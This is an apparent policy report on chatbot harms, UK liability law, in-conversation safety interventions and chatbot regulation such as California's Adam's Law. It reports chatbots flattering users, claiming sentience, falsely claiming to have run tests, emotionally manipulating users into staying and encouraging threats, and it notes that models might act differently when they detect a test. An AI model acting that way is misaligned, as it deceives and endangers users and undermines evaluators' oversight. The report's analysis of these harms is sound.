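Suicide doesn't necessarily break the chain of causation. In Reeves v Commissioner of Police (1999), the House of Lords held the police liable for a prisoner's suicide because they had a duty to guard against it, but halved the damages because he was partly responsible. In Corr v IBC Vehicles (2008), it held an employer liable for the suicide of a worker who had become severely depressed after an accident at work.

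The taskforce suggests that courts could sometimes accept proof of a "material contribution" to the harm instead of the usual proof of causation. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example, in which two waste plants carelessly pollute a river and neither discharge would have done the damage alone. As described there, the principle applies to several wrongdoers, so it may not help a claimant when the other causes of a suicide were illness, loneliness or bereavement.

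### Software is probably not a product yet

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for injuries from defective products in England, Wales and Scotland. It defines a product as goods or electricity. The taskforce concluded that this definition normally covers AI only when it is built into a physical object, which leaves out most standalone chatbots. If a talking toy and a phone app used the same faulty chatbot, a child's family might have a strict liability claim over the toy but not the app.

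A claimant could cite a 2021 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated downloaded software as goods. That case concerned payments to sales agents, and the customers had bought permanent licences, so it is a weak precedent for a monthly chatbot subscription. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which lets ministers set safety rules for products, also defines a product as a "tangible item". The Act doesn't govern compensation, but its definition makes it harder to argue that Parliament already regards standalone software as a product.

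The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) call the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. In October 2026, the Commission's *Product liability* project provisionally proposed treating software and AI systems as products however a company supplies them, creating a new framework for psychiatric harm, and letting courts presume a defect in cases with exceptional difficulties of evidence. The long-stop, the final time limit for claims, would restart if the producer substantially modified the product, which matters for chatbots that companies keep updating.

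These proposals would move British law closer to the EU's, but not soon, because the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and Parliament would still have to legislate after the final report. The main proposals would also extend compensation to damaged data and property used partly for work, but not to savings lost without other damage.

### Inquests may produce evidence before lawsuits do

No UK court appears to have decided a claim over a suicide, delusion or attack blamed on a chatbot. A British family may first obtain reliable evidence about a chatbot's part in a death through a coroner's inquest. The coroner can demand documents and, if the evidence reveals a risk of further deaths, must write to those able to act, but can't decide who is legally liable.

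In 2022, after seeing what social media companies had shown 14-year-old Molly Russell, the coroner at her inquest concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. An inquest into a death involving a chatbot could similarly examine the full chat log. Scotland has no coroners. Instead, the procurator fiscal, the local public prosecutor, investigates such deaths, and a sheriff may hold a fatal accident inquiry.

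### Applying UK law to the three conversations

Assume that each provider runs its own chatbot, which can search the web but did not do so in these conversations.

The family in conversation A has a reasonable negligence claim, supported by the same chat evidence as in the United States and Germany. If the teenager survives with injuries, compensation can include treatment and lost earnings. If the teenager gets help in time, compensation covers mental harm only if it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness.

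If the teenager dies in England or Wales, the parents receive a fixed bereavement award of about £15,000, plus funeral costs and any claim the teenager had before death. Scotland has no fixed amount, and its courts often award bereaved parents far more. In all three nations, people who lose an injury claim brought in good faith usually don't have to pay the other side's legal costs, so suing is less risky than in Germany.

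Ofcom can't currently punish the provider for its chatbot's replies to the teenager, because they were neither search results nor content shared with other users. Next year's regulations may change that, depending on how they deal with intention.

In conversation B, the lost £60,000 is pure economic loss. Since Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964), courts have allowed claims for such loss when the defendant took responsibility for the accuracy of its statements and the claimant reasonably relied on them. The claimants in that case lost because the bank had given its advice "without responsibility". A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would give the provider a similar defence, although the provider's advertising could weaken that defence.

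The user could allege misrepresentation if the chatbot falsely claimed to have tested the engine. But the traditional rules depend on human intention and agency, as *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) points out, and no human made the claim. The user could also sue for breach of contract. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must provide paid services with reasonable care and skill, and what it tells customers about a service can become part of the contract. The user would still have to show that the provider could have expected a careless reply to cost someone their savings. Regulators would have little to enforce under the Online Safety Act, because mistaken praise is not fraud unless somebody is dishonest.

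The stranger in conversation C has suffered an ordinary physical injury but would struggle to establish a duty of care. In Palmer v Tees Health Authority (1999), the Court of Appeal held that a health authority owed no duty to a child whom a psychiatric patient had killed, because it could not have identified her as a likely victim. In Mitchell v Glasgow City Council (2009), a Scottish case, the House of Lords held that a council had no duty to warn a tenant about the violent neighbour who killed him. The stranger would have to argue that the chatbot helped create the danger by praising violence, whereas those public bodies had only failed to prevent harm.

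If that argument succeeded, the stranger could recover the full loss from the provider, which could then seek a share from the attacker. Otherwise, the stranger can apply to the state's criminal injuries compensation scheme, which covers England, Wales and Scotland and pays up to £500,000. An applicant must show that a violent crime caused the injury but doesn't have to prove anything about the chatbot.

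## Interventions during a conversation

A provider can intervene while a conversation is still going on, with measures that range from a line of text on the screen to a report to the police. This section describes them in roughly the order a user would meet them.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

New York requires a reminder every three hours telling users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to MSUToday (2026). Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* lists measures with similar notices in Rhode Island, Illinois, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Washington. Legislators hope that users will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember it is a machine.

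Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who research public health and media, dispute the value of reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot in an opinion paper from February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, people in relationships with chatbots usually know what they are talking to. Some confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them more attached. The researchers also worry that a reminder could hurt a lonely user, and that a suicidal user might come to see death as a way of joining the chatbot. They rely on related studies because nobody seems to have tested the reminders in a trial.

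An opinion article in Undark (2025) takes the opposite view and calls for frequent reminders, including reminders of the chatbot's limits. Reminders of those limits are more promising against a delusional spiral. In conversation B, a notice that the chatbot has run no tests on the engine would contradict the belief that is costing the user money.

The EU's duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI has an exception for obvious cases, so it may not cover ChatGPT, as Tech Policy Press points out. In the chat logs of users who reported harm, chatbots described themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages, so one reminder every three hours would be heavily outnumbered by such claims.

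### Prompts to take a break

ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, and California requires such prompts every three hours for users the company knows are minors. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots that go further. Providers would have to prompt users of any age to pause after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to remind users that they are talking to AI when they first use the service, log in again, or show signs of dependence. The last trigger is the most relevant to drift because it depends on the user's condition rather than on time.

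No published trial appears to have tested whether break prompts in chatbots help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a related experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. But an average over 183 people is weak evidence about someone who chats for 14 hours a day, as Allan Brooks allegedly did.

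A companion app can also undo a break prompt by urging the user to stay in its next reply. Five of the six apps in the Harvard audit of farewells used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. Starting a new chat after the break might help more than returning to the old one, provided that stored memories don't carry the harmful theme into it.

### Crisis messages

When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT is supposed to recommend 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK, or an international directory of helplines elsewhere. California and New York require companion chatbots to make such referrals. The referral is easy to trigger when the user is explicit and much harder when the signs are indirect. *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Jackson, 2025) cites research by the think tank RAND that found ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude responded inconsistently to suicide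 questions of intermediate risk.

OpenAI's October 2025 update aimed to improve the whole reply, including the helpline referral. The company says unsatisfactory replies in real use fell by 65% to 80% compared with the 15 August version of GPT-5. It also published two other measures, which give rather different impressions.

| Subject | Fewer poor replies in real use | Fewer poor replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Automated score, previous GPT-5 and updated version |
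|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

On the automated test for psychosis and mania, the share of poor replies fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of about 89%. Clinicians found a drop of only 39%. The two comparisons use different older models, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated grader was too generous. The clinicians' figure is still safer to rely on, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI warned in the accompanying safety report that it had deliberately picked hard cases and that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use.

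All these figures measure the chatbots' replies, not whether anyone called a helpline or felt safer afterwards. A chatbot can also send a good message and later a bad one, as Adam Raine's parents allege happened to him. The editorial *When Compliance Is Not Safety* argues that rules like those in California reward disclosures and written protocols more than proven behaviour in a crisis. A better test would count how many of the 20 or 50 replies after each helpline message contradict it.

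### Whole-conversation monitoring

Whole-conversation monitoring means checking where an entire conversation is heading instead of checking each message alone. No law in the United States, the EU or the UK explicitly requires it. OpenAI's version trains models on conversations where danger emerges gradually and uses stored summaries of earlier warning signs.

OpenAI reports that the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score matters more because an inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary user as dangerous in later chats. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so the extra caution doesn't seem to spoil normal conversations. The system covers only self-harm and harm to others, so it would not react to conversation B until the user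 mentioned one of them.

The experiment by Shimgekar and colleagues did cover delusions. It gave the chatbot a score for each user message, which reversed the rise in delusion-related language. The method needs no retraining, and it also worked in conversations of 20 and 50 turns. Two people read 100 of the conversations, and their judgements matched the presence or absence of the intervention 88% of the time. Nobody has published a similar trial with real users.

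A provider that monitors this way has to infer something about a user's mental state, often without the user knowing. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may be health-related data and call for consent and clear rules on escalation. In the EU, a company generally needs a special legal ground, such as explicit consent, to process health data. Scoring a message and immediately discarding the score is much less intrusive than keeping a file on the user, but drift over several weeks is hard to detect without some record.

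### Routing to a safer model or ending the chat

Since 2025 OpenAI has routed some sensitive conversations to safer models. This can help because models respond very differently to the same history. But the new model usually reads the old model's replies and may continue in the same way, as Gemini and Claude did with Brooks's conversation. OpenAI has published no comparison of conversations with and without routing, so the effect of routing alone is unknown.

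Ending the chat removes the context altogether but risks abandoning someone in danger. Jackson reports that an OpenAI safety employee told The New York Times the company had trained ChatGPT not to cut off users who discuss suicide, because users find being cut off jarring. In their original complaint, Adam Raine's parents asked the court to require that any conversation about suicide methods end automatically.

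OpenAI changed its approach to violence on 30 October 2026, when it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if someone keeps fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may also pause the account if this happens several times. In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive chats, but told them not to do so if a user might be about to harm themselves or others. Neither company has published evidence on which approach is safer. A user whose chat ends can open another one, or switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

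### How many alerts would be correct?

The remaining interventions bring in other people, so false alarms become more serious. Suppose a provider screens 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are at risk of suicide. That share matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Assume that the provider's detector catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These error rates are invented for the example.

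| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At risk (1,500) | 1,350 | 150 |
| Not at risk (998,500) | 9,985 | 988,515 |

The detector flags 11,335 people, of whom 1,350 (about 12%) are at risk. If the provider responds by showing a helpline number, it might save the lives of people in that group, and most of the other 9,985 will lose a few seconds. If the provider calls the police instead, officers will visit about seven people who are not at risk for every one who is. Some of those visits would be frightening, and a few could be dangerous.

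A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people at risk. If it caught only half of those at risk and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the others, 750 of about 850 alerts (88%) would be correct, but it would miss the other 750 people at risk. A provider can sensibly use the looser setting to suggest helplines and the stricter one before contacting anybody outside the conversation.

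Planned violence is probably much rarer than suicidal intent, so an even smaller share of alerts would be correct. If 10 of the million users were planning an attack, the first detector would find nine of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Only about one alert in 1,100 would be correct.

### Alerts to a parent or trusted contact

When Adam Raine died, ChatGPT had no way to alert a user's family. Jackson reports that his mother told NBC News, "It knows that he's suicidal with a plan, and it doesn't do anything." Later in 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which include alerts when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress but don't give parents access to the chats.

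Adult ChatGPT users can nominate another adult to be alerted if they seem to be at serious risk of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The nominee has a week to accept. If the system detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A trained reviewer then decides whether to send a short alert, which includes no transcript or details of the chat. OpenAI aims to review each case in under an hour. Zane Shamblin's last conversation lasted more than four hours, so an alert that fast could have reached someone before it ended, if the feature had existed and he had signed up.

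A trusted-contact feature relies on people choosing a contact before they need one, and either person can cancel at any time. Someone in a delusional spiral may see no reason to sign up, or may remove a relative who starts to question their delusion. For a teenager with abusive parents, an alert could make things worse at home. China's draft rules would require a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatens suicide or self-harm, and would require the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

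An independent test suggests that the parental alerts often fail. In August 2026, OpenAI promised stronger protections and more controls for parents in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but none of these discussions triggered an alert. The Institute also found that some protections had got worse, although ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play.

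New test accounts lack the history that OpenAI's system may use to judge risk, and reviewers might have recognised some of the chats as tests. Neither possibility would reassure parents much, since a real teenager's account is also new at first. If a parent takes the lack of an alert as a sign that all is well, having the feature is worse than not having it.

### Human review

A human reviewer can read the surrounding conversation and notice that the "attack" is part of a novel. OpenAI sends flagged accounts to trained staff, who can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Users can appeal. If the reviewers in the screening example passed on 90% of the correct alerts and only 5% of the false ones, 1,215 of the remaining 1,714 or so alerts would be correct, or 71%. The reviewers would also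 have dismissed alerts about 135 people who were at risk.

People can't review every flagged conversation. At the example's rates, 900 million weekly users would generate about 10 million flags a week. If each took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need more than 21,000 full-time reviewers, but it describes a small team. Its software must therefore discard most of the doubtful cases before anybody sees them, and mistakes it makes in doing so may never be discovered.

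Reviewers also make mistakes and disagree. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages in June 2025, and the company still decided not to tell the police.

Review intrudes on users who did nothing wrong, because a stranger reads something they thought was private. After OpenAI described its review process in August 2025, the German news site heise online asked whether the company scans every chat, including those of paying customers who had opted out of training. OpenAI had not answered when the site published its article, *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*.

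### Reports to the police

OpenAI's policy on police reports has become steadily less restrictive.

| Date | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Bans the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account without a report, having found no "credible and imminent planning" |
| August 2025 | May report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but does not report self-harm, to protect users' privacy |
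| February 2026 | Says a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and would now report the account banned in June |
| April 2026 | States that it notifies the police of any imminent and credible risk to others |
| October 2026 | Announces more than 200 reports between July and September |

The Tumbler Ridge attack accelerated this change but probably didn't start it. O'Leary wrote two weeks after the attack that OpenAI had been revising its criteria for several months. She didn't mention any review of accounts the company had banned under the older rules, though such a review might have led the police to the attacker in time. Canadian ministers had threatened to change the law quickly if OpenAI didn't improve its procedures, according to The Logic. OpenAI promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular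 checks of its detection thresholds.

The argument against reporting users to the police is easy to underrate after a massacre. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, the law firm that represents the Raines, cites OpenAI's concern that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. Edelson criticises the company's decision, but the concern is reasonable when most alerts are false. People with violent or suicidal thoughts may also stop mentioning them if they expect a police visit, and then nobody can respond. In September 2025, Sam Altman called it "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about suicidal minors if their parents could not be reached, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. OpenAI's April 2026 policy, however, mentions police reports only for harm to others.

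The law leaves providers much discretion over whether to report dangerous conversations. A US statute allows communications companies to disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require them to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life, though a private chat with a chatbot may not count as hosted content.

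OpenAI reported users to the police just over 200 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once for every 4.5 million weekly users, so it is not reporting every violent remark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier total for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. OpenAI says the reports are helping to disrupt violent plots, and promises a safety report in early 2027. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests. OpenAI may now alert the police on its own initiative more often than the police ask it for chats, although one request can cover several accounts.

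In March 2026, a 25-year-old Florida man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up and soon moved on to threats of rape and murder, according to Ifeng's *Florida man described a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend to ChatGPT, and OpenAI reported him* (2026, title translated from Chinese). OpenAI alerted the FBI. His former girlfriend had saved many threatening messages he had sent her directly, so the police had evidence besides the chats. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation.

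A farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI told the FBI about his chat and the FBI passed the information on. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. After his release, he had to wear a court-ordered electronic tag and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that investigators received only the farmer's side of the chat, Rijo reports.

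The Florida police also received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The messages alone may be enough to judge whether someone is dangerous today, but the police would need the replies to judge whether the chatbot encouraged the plan, which could matter to the user's defence and to any victim who sues OpenAI. A provider that reports a user therefore also decides how much the police learn about its own product.

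### The order to keep an alleged stalker's account closed

In April 2026 a woman asked the San Francisco Superior Court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes her allegations that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her, wrote false clinical reports portraying her as abusive, and encouraged him to send her death threats. He sent the reports to her family, friends and colleagues. He was arrested in January on four felony counts, found unfit to stand trial, and later released from a mental health facility, allegedly because of a procedural failure by the state.

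The woman also alleges that human review made things worse. OpenAI's software reportedly closed the man's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". The next day a member of the safety team restored it, although the chats named people he was targeting. She says she later sent OpenAI a notice of abuse and the company did nothing. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The date of her notice and what the reviewer saw in August should help establish whose version is closer to the truth.

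She sued on 9 April, and on 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May. He also ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April. The judge did not have to decide whether OpenAI was liable. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order placed little burden on the company, while lifting the suspension could have put her in danger.

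Under the order, the man lost access to the service, and his private chats went to the lawyers of the woman he allegedly stalked. That is a serious intrusion, but it is much easier to justify than screening a million strangers, because the court had an identified victim and a history of criminal charges. The order may not have completely protected the woman, since a person whose account is locked can open another, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did after her ban.

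## Rules on the product and the company

A provider or a judge usually locks an account only after a conversation has gone wrong. Legislators can act earlier, by deciding who may use a chatbot, which features it may have, and what its provider must test and disclose. US state legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026).

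### The bill California vetoed and the laws that followed

In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations, or putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. In his message, reprinted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), he called such behaviour abhorrent but feared that the restrictions would amount to a total ban. He also argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely.

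The trade association CCIA (2025) had asked for the veto, citing vague definitions and risks to privacy. Its coalition argued that the same advice on healthy eating could help most users but encourage an eating disorder in another, so a general-purpose chatbot could comply only by excluding minors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that the bill targeted the most harmful characteristics and would have allowed educational tools.

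Newsom was right about the wording, because no provider can show that a language model is incapable of a bad reply. Huang and colleagues tested models with opening messages chosen as likely to provoke failures, and even the best performer, Grok-4.7, broke at least one of their rules in response to 32% of them.

Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), with independent audits and published child safety policies. Other child safety groups criticised its loopholes and how it was proposed. The two organisations halted the effort, and legislators built on the measure's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

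The result was Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law requires "reasonable measures" against 14 kinds of behaviour, so a company can comply even if its chatbot sometimes fails.

New York's law imposes outright bans and builds on the language of California's vetoed bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, citing "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, 2026). The table draws on the statute text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) for California, and on Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* for New York.

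| | California (Adam's Law) | New York (S9051B) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Approach | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, and default limits on memory, notifications and time | Ban on 12 categories of unsafe feature |
| User's age unknown | Child protections apply | Child protections apply |
| Who enforces it | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents | Attorney general |
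| Highest civil penalty | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation | $25,000 per violation |

New York's law exempts a customer-service or research chatbot only if it can't answer questions on other topics, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that ChatGPT is exempt. Because a feature can count as unsafe for what it does "at any point" in a conversation, a company can't defend itself by showing that its chatbot behaved well in the first turn.

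### Age checks and bans for under-18s

Character.AI went further than either law. In October 2025, after several lawsuits, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s the following month, though they could still make videos and stories with its characters. The company cited questions from regulators and the press about how such chat affects teenagers even when content filters work. That concern applies to drift, since the harm may come from the user's relationship with the chatbot rather than from any reply a filter would block.

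The main objection to a ban is that a teenager who depends on a character may move to an app with weaker safeguards. Character.AI made its cut-off less abrupt by first capping teenagers' daily chat time. Nobody appears to have published a study of what those users did next.

Australia bases age checks on what a chatbot can produce. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, providers of companion chatbots capable of producing sexual or self-harm content must keep it from children, which generally means checking users' ages. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. Teenagers can still use a homework assistant under this approach, but it relies on providers knowing what their chatbots might produce, which a short test may not reveal.

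Any age check also affects adults, who may have to give identity documents to a company that already holds their private conversations. California tries to avoid this with an age bracket that parents set on a child's phone or computer. The device passes on only the bracket, but the method fails if the child borrows an adult's laptop. New York requires companies to offer a check that doesn't use government identification and to delete the age data afterwards.

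### Limits on affection, memory and time

The sponsor of New York's law described chatbots that act sad when a young user leaves, making the child feel guilty and stay longer. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the law restricts simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use of something a child confided earlier. Advocates have offered other states a similar model in Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), which sets design duties for features likely to cause compulsive use or emotional dependence in minors.

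Companies may find even the simplest of these rules hard to follow. Huang and colleagues checked whether chatbots disclosed that they were AI when a user seemed to mistake them for a person. Grok-4.7 failed to do so in 53% of checks and GPT-6-Astra in 59%.

Adam's Law adds default limits that only a parent can change. A child can chat for up to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, with push notifications and memory turned off. The industry group TechNet objected that these limits make little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. Parents can adjust the limits for such a teenager, but if they never link an account, the defaults stay in place. One supporter asked for a ban on unpredictable rewards that keep children chatting, but the final law doesn't explicitly include one.

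Time limits alone won't prevent drift, because the conversation can continue the next day. More relevant is the rule on memory, which lets a company leave memory on by default for users aged 16 and 17 only with "effective guardrails against the risk of degradation" of its child safety measures, such as limits on multi-turn conversations. Statutes rarely address drift this directly.

The same law repeals SB 243's requirement to remind users known to be minors to take a break every three hours. If the repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws, no break reminders will be required until the replacement rules start in July.

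Courts could order a similar range of remedies. In *Designing Technology Remedies* (May 2026), Chapman, Cooper and colleagues draw on nearly 100 earlier court orders and settlements to recommend what judges should require of chatbot and social media companies. They favour banning unsafe features and changing default settings, because few people use optional safety controls. They also suggest limiting how a chatbot stores and uses memories within and across sessions. Several of them work for Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing OpenAI, so they have an interest in strong remedies.

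One of their proposals is a universal-holdout experiment, in which a company withholds features from a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with everyone else. Such an experiment would also help show whether memory makes drift worse, if memory were the feature withheld.

### What a useful long-conversation test would require

From July 2027, companies in California must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. Industry groups had complained that yearly assessments would be unworkable and that publishing them would make companies less candid. The final law requires assessments before releases rather than every year, and companies have to publish only a general safety policy. Companies also choose their own tests, so a company might rely on single prompts and learn almost nothing about long conversations.

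A better test would use simulated users modelled on the teenager, the inventor and the lonely adult in conversations A, B and C. The testers would keep facts such as the inventor's savings fixed. They would also need to include harmless users, such as a student writing a sad short story, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by treating every conversation as dangerous.

Each run should last about 300 turns, spread over dozens of chats and several simulated weeks, with memory on. To check whether the long history caused the results, the testers would repeat some runs with memory off and others with all the relevant facts in the opening message.

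Chatbots answer differently each time, so a few test runs can miss a serious failure. If a chatbot fails badly in one run out of 50, ten runs have only an 18% chance of showing at least one failure, while 150 runs have a 95% chance.

The pass mark should apply to the worst stretch of replies in a run rather than to the average. If the first 280 replies are safe but only 8 of the last 20 are, the chatbot averages 96% and would meet a 95% pass mark, even though it was safe only 40% of the time in those last 20 replies. People should also read the worst stretch, because its low score may be an automatic judge's mistake. A chatbot should fail if any reply helps a teenager hide a suicide plan, whatever its other scores.

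Testing has to continue after release. OpenAI's April 2025 update suddenly made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, and a change to memory or to the chatbot's standing instructions could have a similar effect. A smaller set of runs might be enough for minor changes. Even the full set, with 300 runs of 300 turns for each of the three users, requires 270,000 replies, a modest number for a company of OpenAI's size.

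Companies could train their models to pass the tests, and a model might behave better if it detects that it is being tested. An outside tester can reduce both problems by keeping the scripts secret and changing them regularly. Comparing the results with real chat logs would help show whether the simulated users behave like real ones.

No regulator in the United States, the EU, the UK or Australia appears to require a test like this. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to test them, but it doesn't require the tests to include long conversations with vulnerable users. In a December 2025 letter, 42 US attorneys general asked companies to test for sycophantic and delusional replies before release, and to recall products if they couldn't stop such replies, but the letter set no minimum length for the test conversations. California's memory rule comes closest, because a company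 would find it hard to show that its guardrails against degradation are "effective" without testing long conversations.

### Independent audits

Adam's Law requires companies to get an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later, and then every two years. They also need one before any major update that their own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. California's attorney general receives a summary of the auditor's report and can demand the full report for cause, while the public sees only a general summary.

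Audits were among the most disputed parts of the bill. TechNet argued that they are expensive, expose sensitive technical information and don't necessarily improve on a company's own evaluations. The last point is unconvincing because OpenAI's internal evaluations missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Cost is a fairer concern, especially for start-ups, and legislators exempted companies with under $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. The exemption would probably cover most companion apps, given how little Character.AI's platform sold for at auction.

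Legislators made other concessions. The June draft called for yearly audits, access to audit data for researchers and an annual public report. According to CalMatters (2026), an intermediate draft would also have imposed a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk. None of these provisions is in the final law.

A more basic limitation of the required audit is that it mainly checks whether a company has suitable policies and follows them. If those policies never mention long conversations, the company could pass with a chatbot that becomes dangerous at turn 300.

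### Public reports and serious incidents

California will publish the yearly counts of crisis referrals that SB 243 requires. Newsom said this would help policymakers understand how companion chatbots affect mental health. But the counts are hard to interpret on their own, because a rise could mean more users, more distress or better detection. Companies should also report how often a later reply contradicted the referral. A company that made 10,000 referrals and contradicted 500 of them would have a worse record than one that made 20,000 and contradicted 100.

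Under Adam's Law, a company that knows a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant chats for at least three years, which could help a family considering a lawsuit. Other people will be able to report dangers to the company and, by 2028, consumers will be able to complain to the attorney general. The June draft would also have let the public read other people's reports. Adam's Law does not require companies to tell the state about a child's death, whereas EU law requires providers of the most capable models to report deaths and serious harm to regulators.

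The attorneys general went further in their letter, asking for a public log of incidents and for companies to notify users who had received harmful replies. But a company's report could become evidence against it in court, which gives it a reason not to investigate. US aviation law addresses this problem by barring the official accident board's reports from civil damages cases, while still letting victims use the underlying facts. A similar rule for chatbots would let regulators learn from a death without deciding who was to blame.

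### Protections that leave adults free to choose

Almost all of these protections cover only children, but Allan Brooks was 48 and Stein-Erik Soelberg was 56. The campaign group Oakland Privacy asked California to apply its bill to everyone. That would have protected more people, but also stopped adults from choosing a chatbot as a romantic companion or working with one for three hours.

Under New York's law, adults who don't verify their age get the children's version. An adult who skips verification for privacy reasons therefore gets protections that Brooks could have removed by proving his age.

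Rules are easier to justify when adults would have little reason to opt out of them. Rules against chatbots that invent test results or become less safe after 200 turns are examples. Testing chatbots in long conversations with simulated users would not restrict what adults can discuss or require anyone to monitor their private chats. Incident reports would also restrict adults little if companies removed identifying details.

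Huang and colleagues propose defaults for simulated affection that an informed adult can override, for example by asking for role-play. But someone who agrees to a fantasy at turn 1 may believe it by turn 300. A provider could ask for consent again, although Chapman and colleagues warn that people stop paying attention to frequent prompts. It would make more sense to ask only when the stakes change, such as when a fictional character starts giving advice about the user's real bank account.
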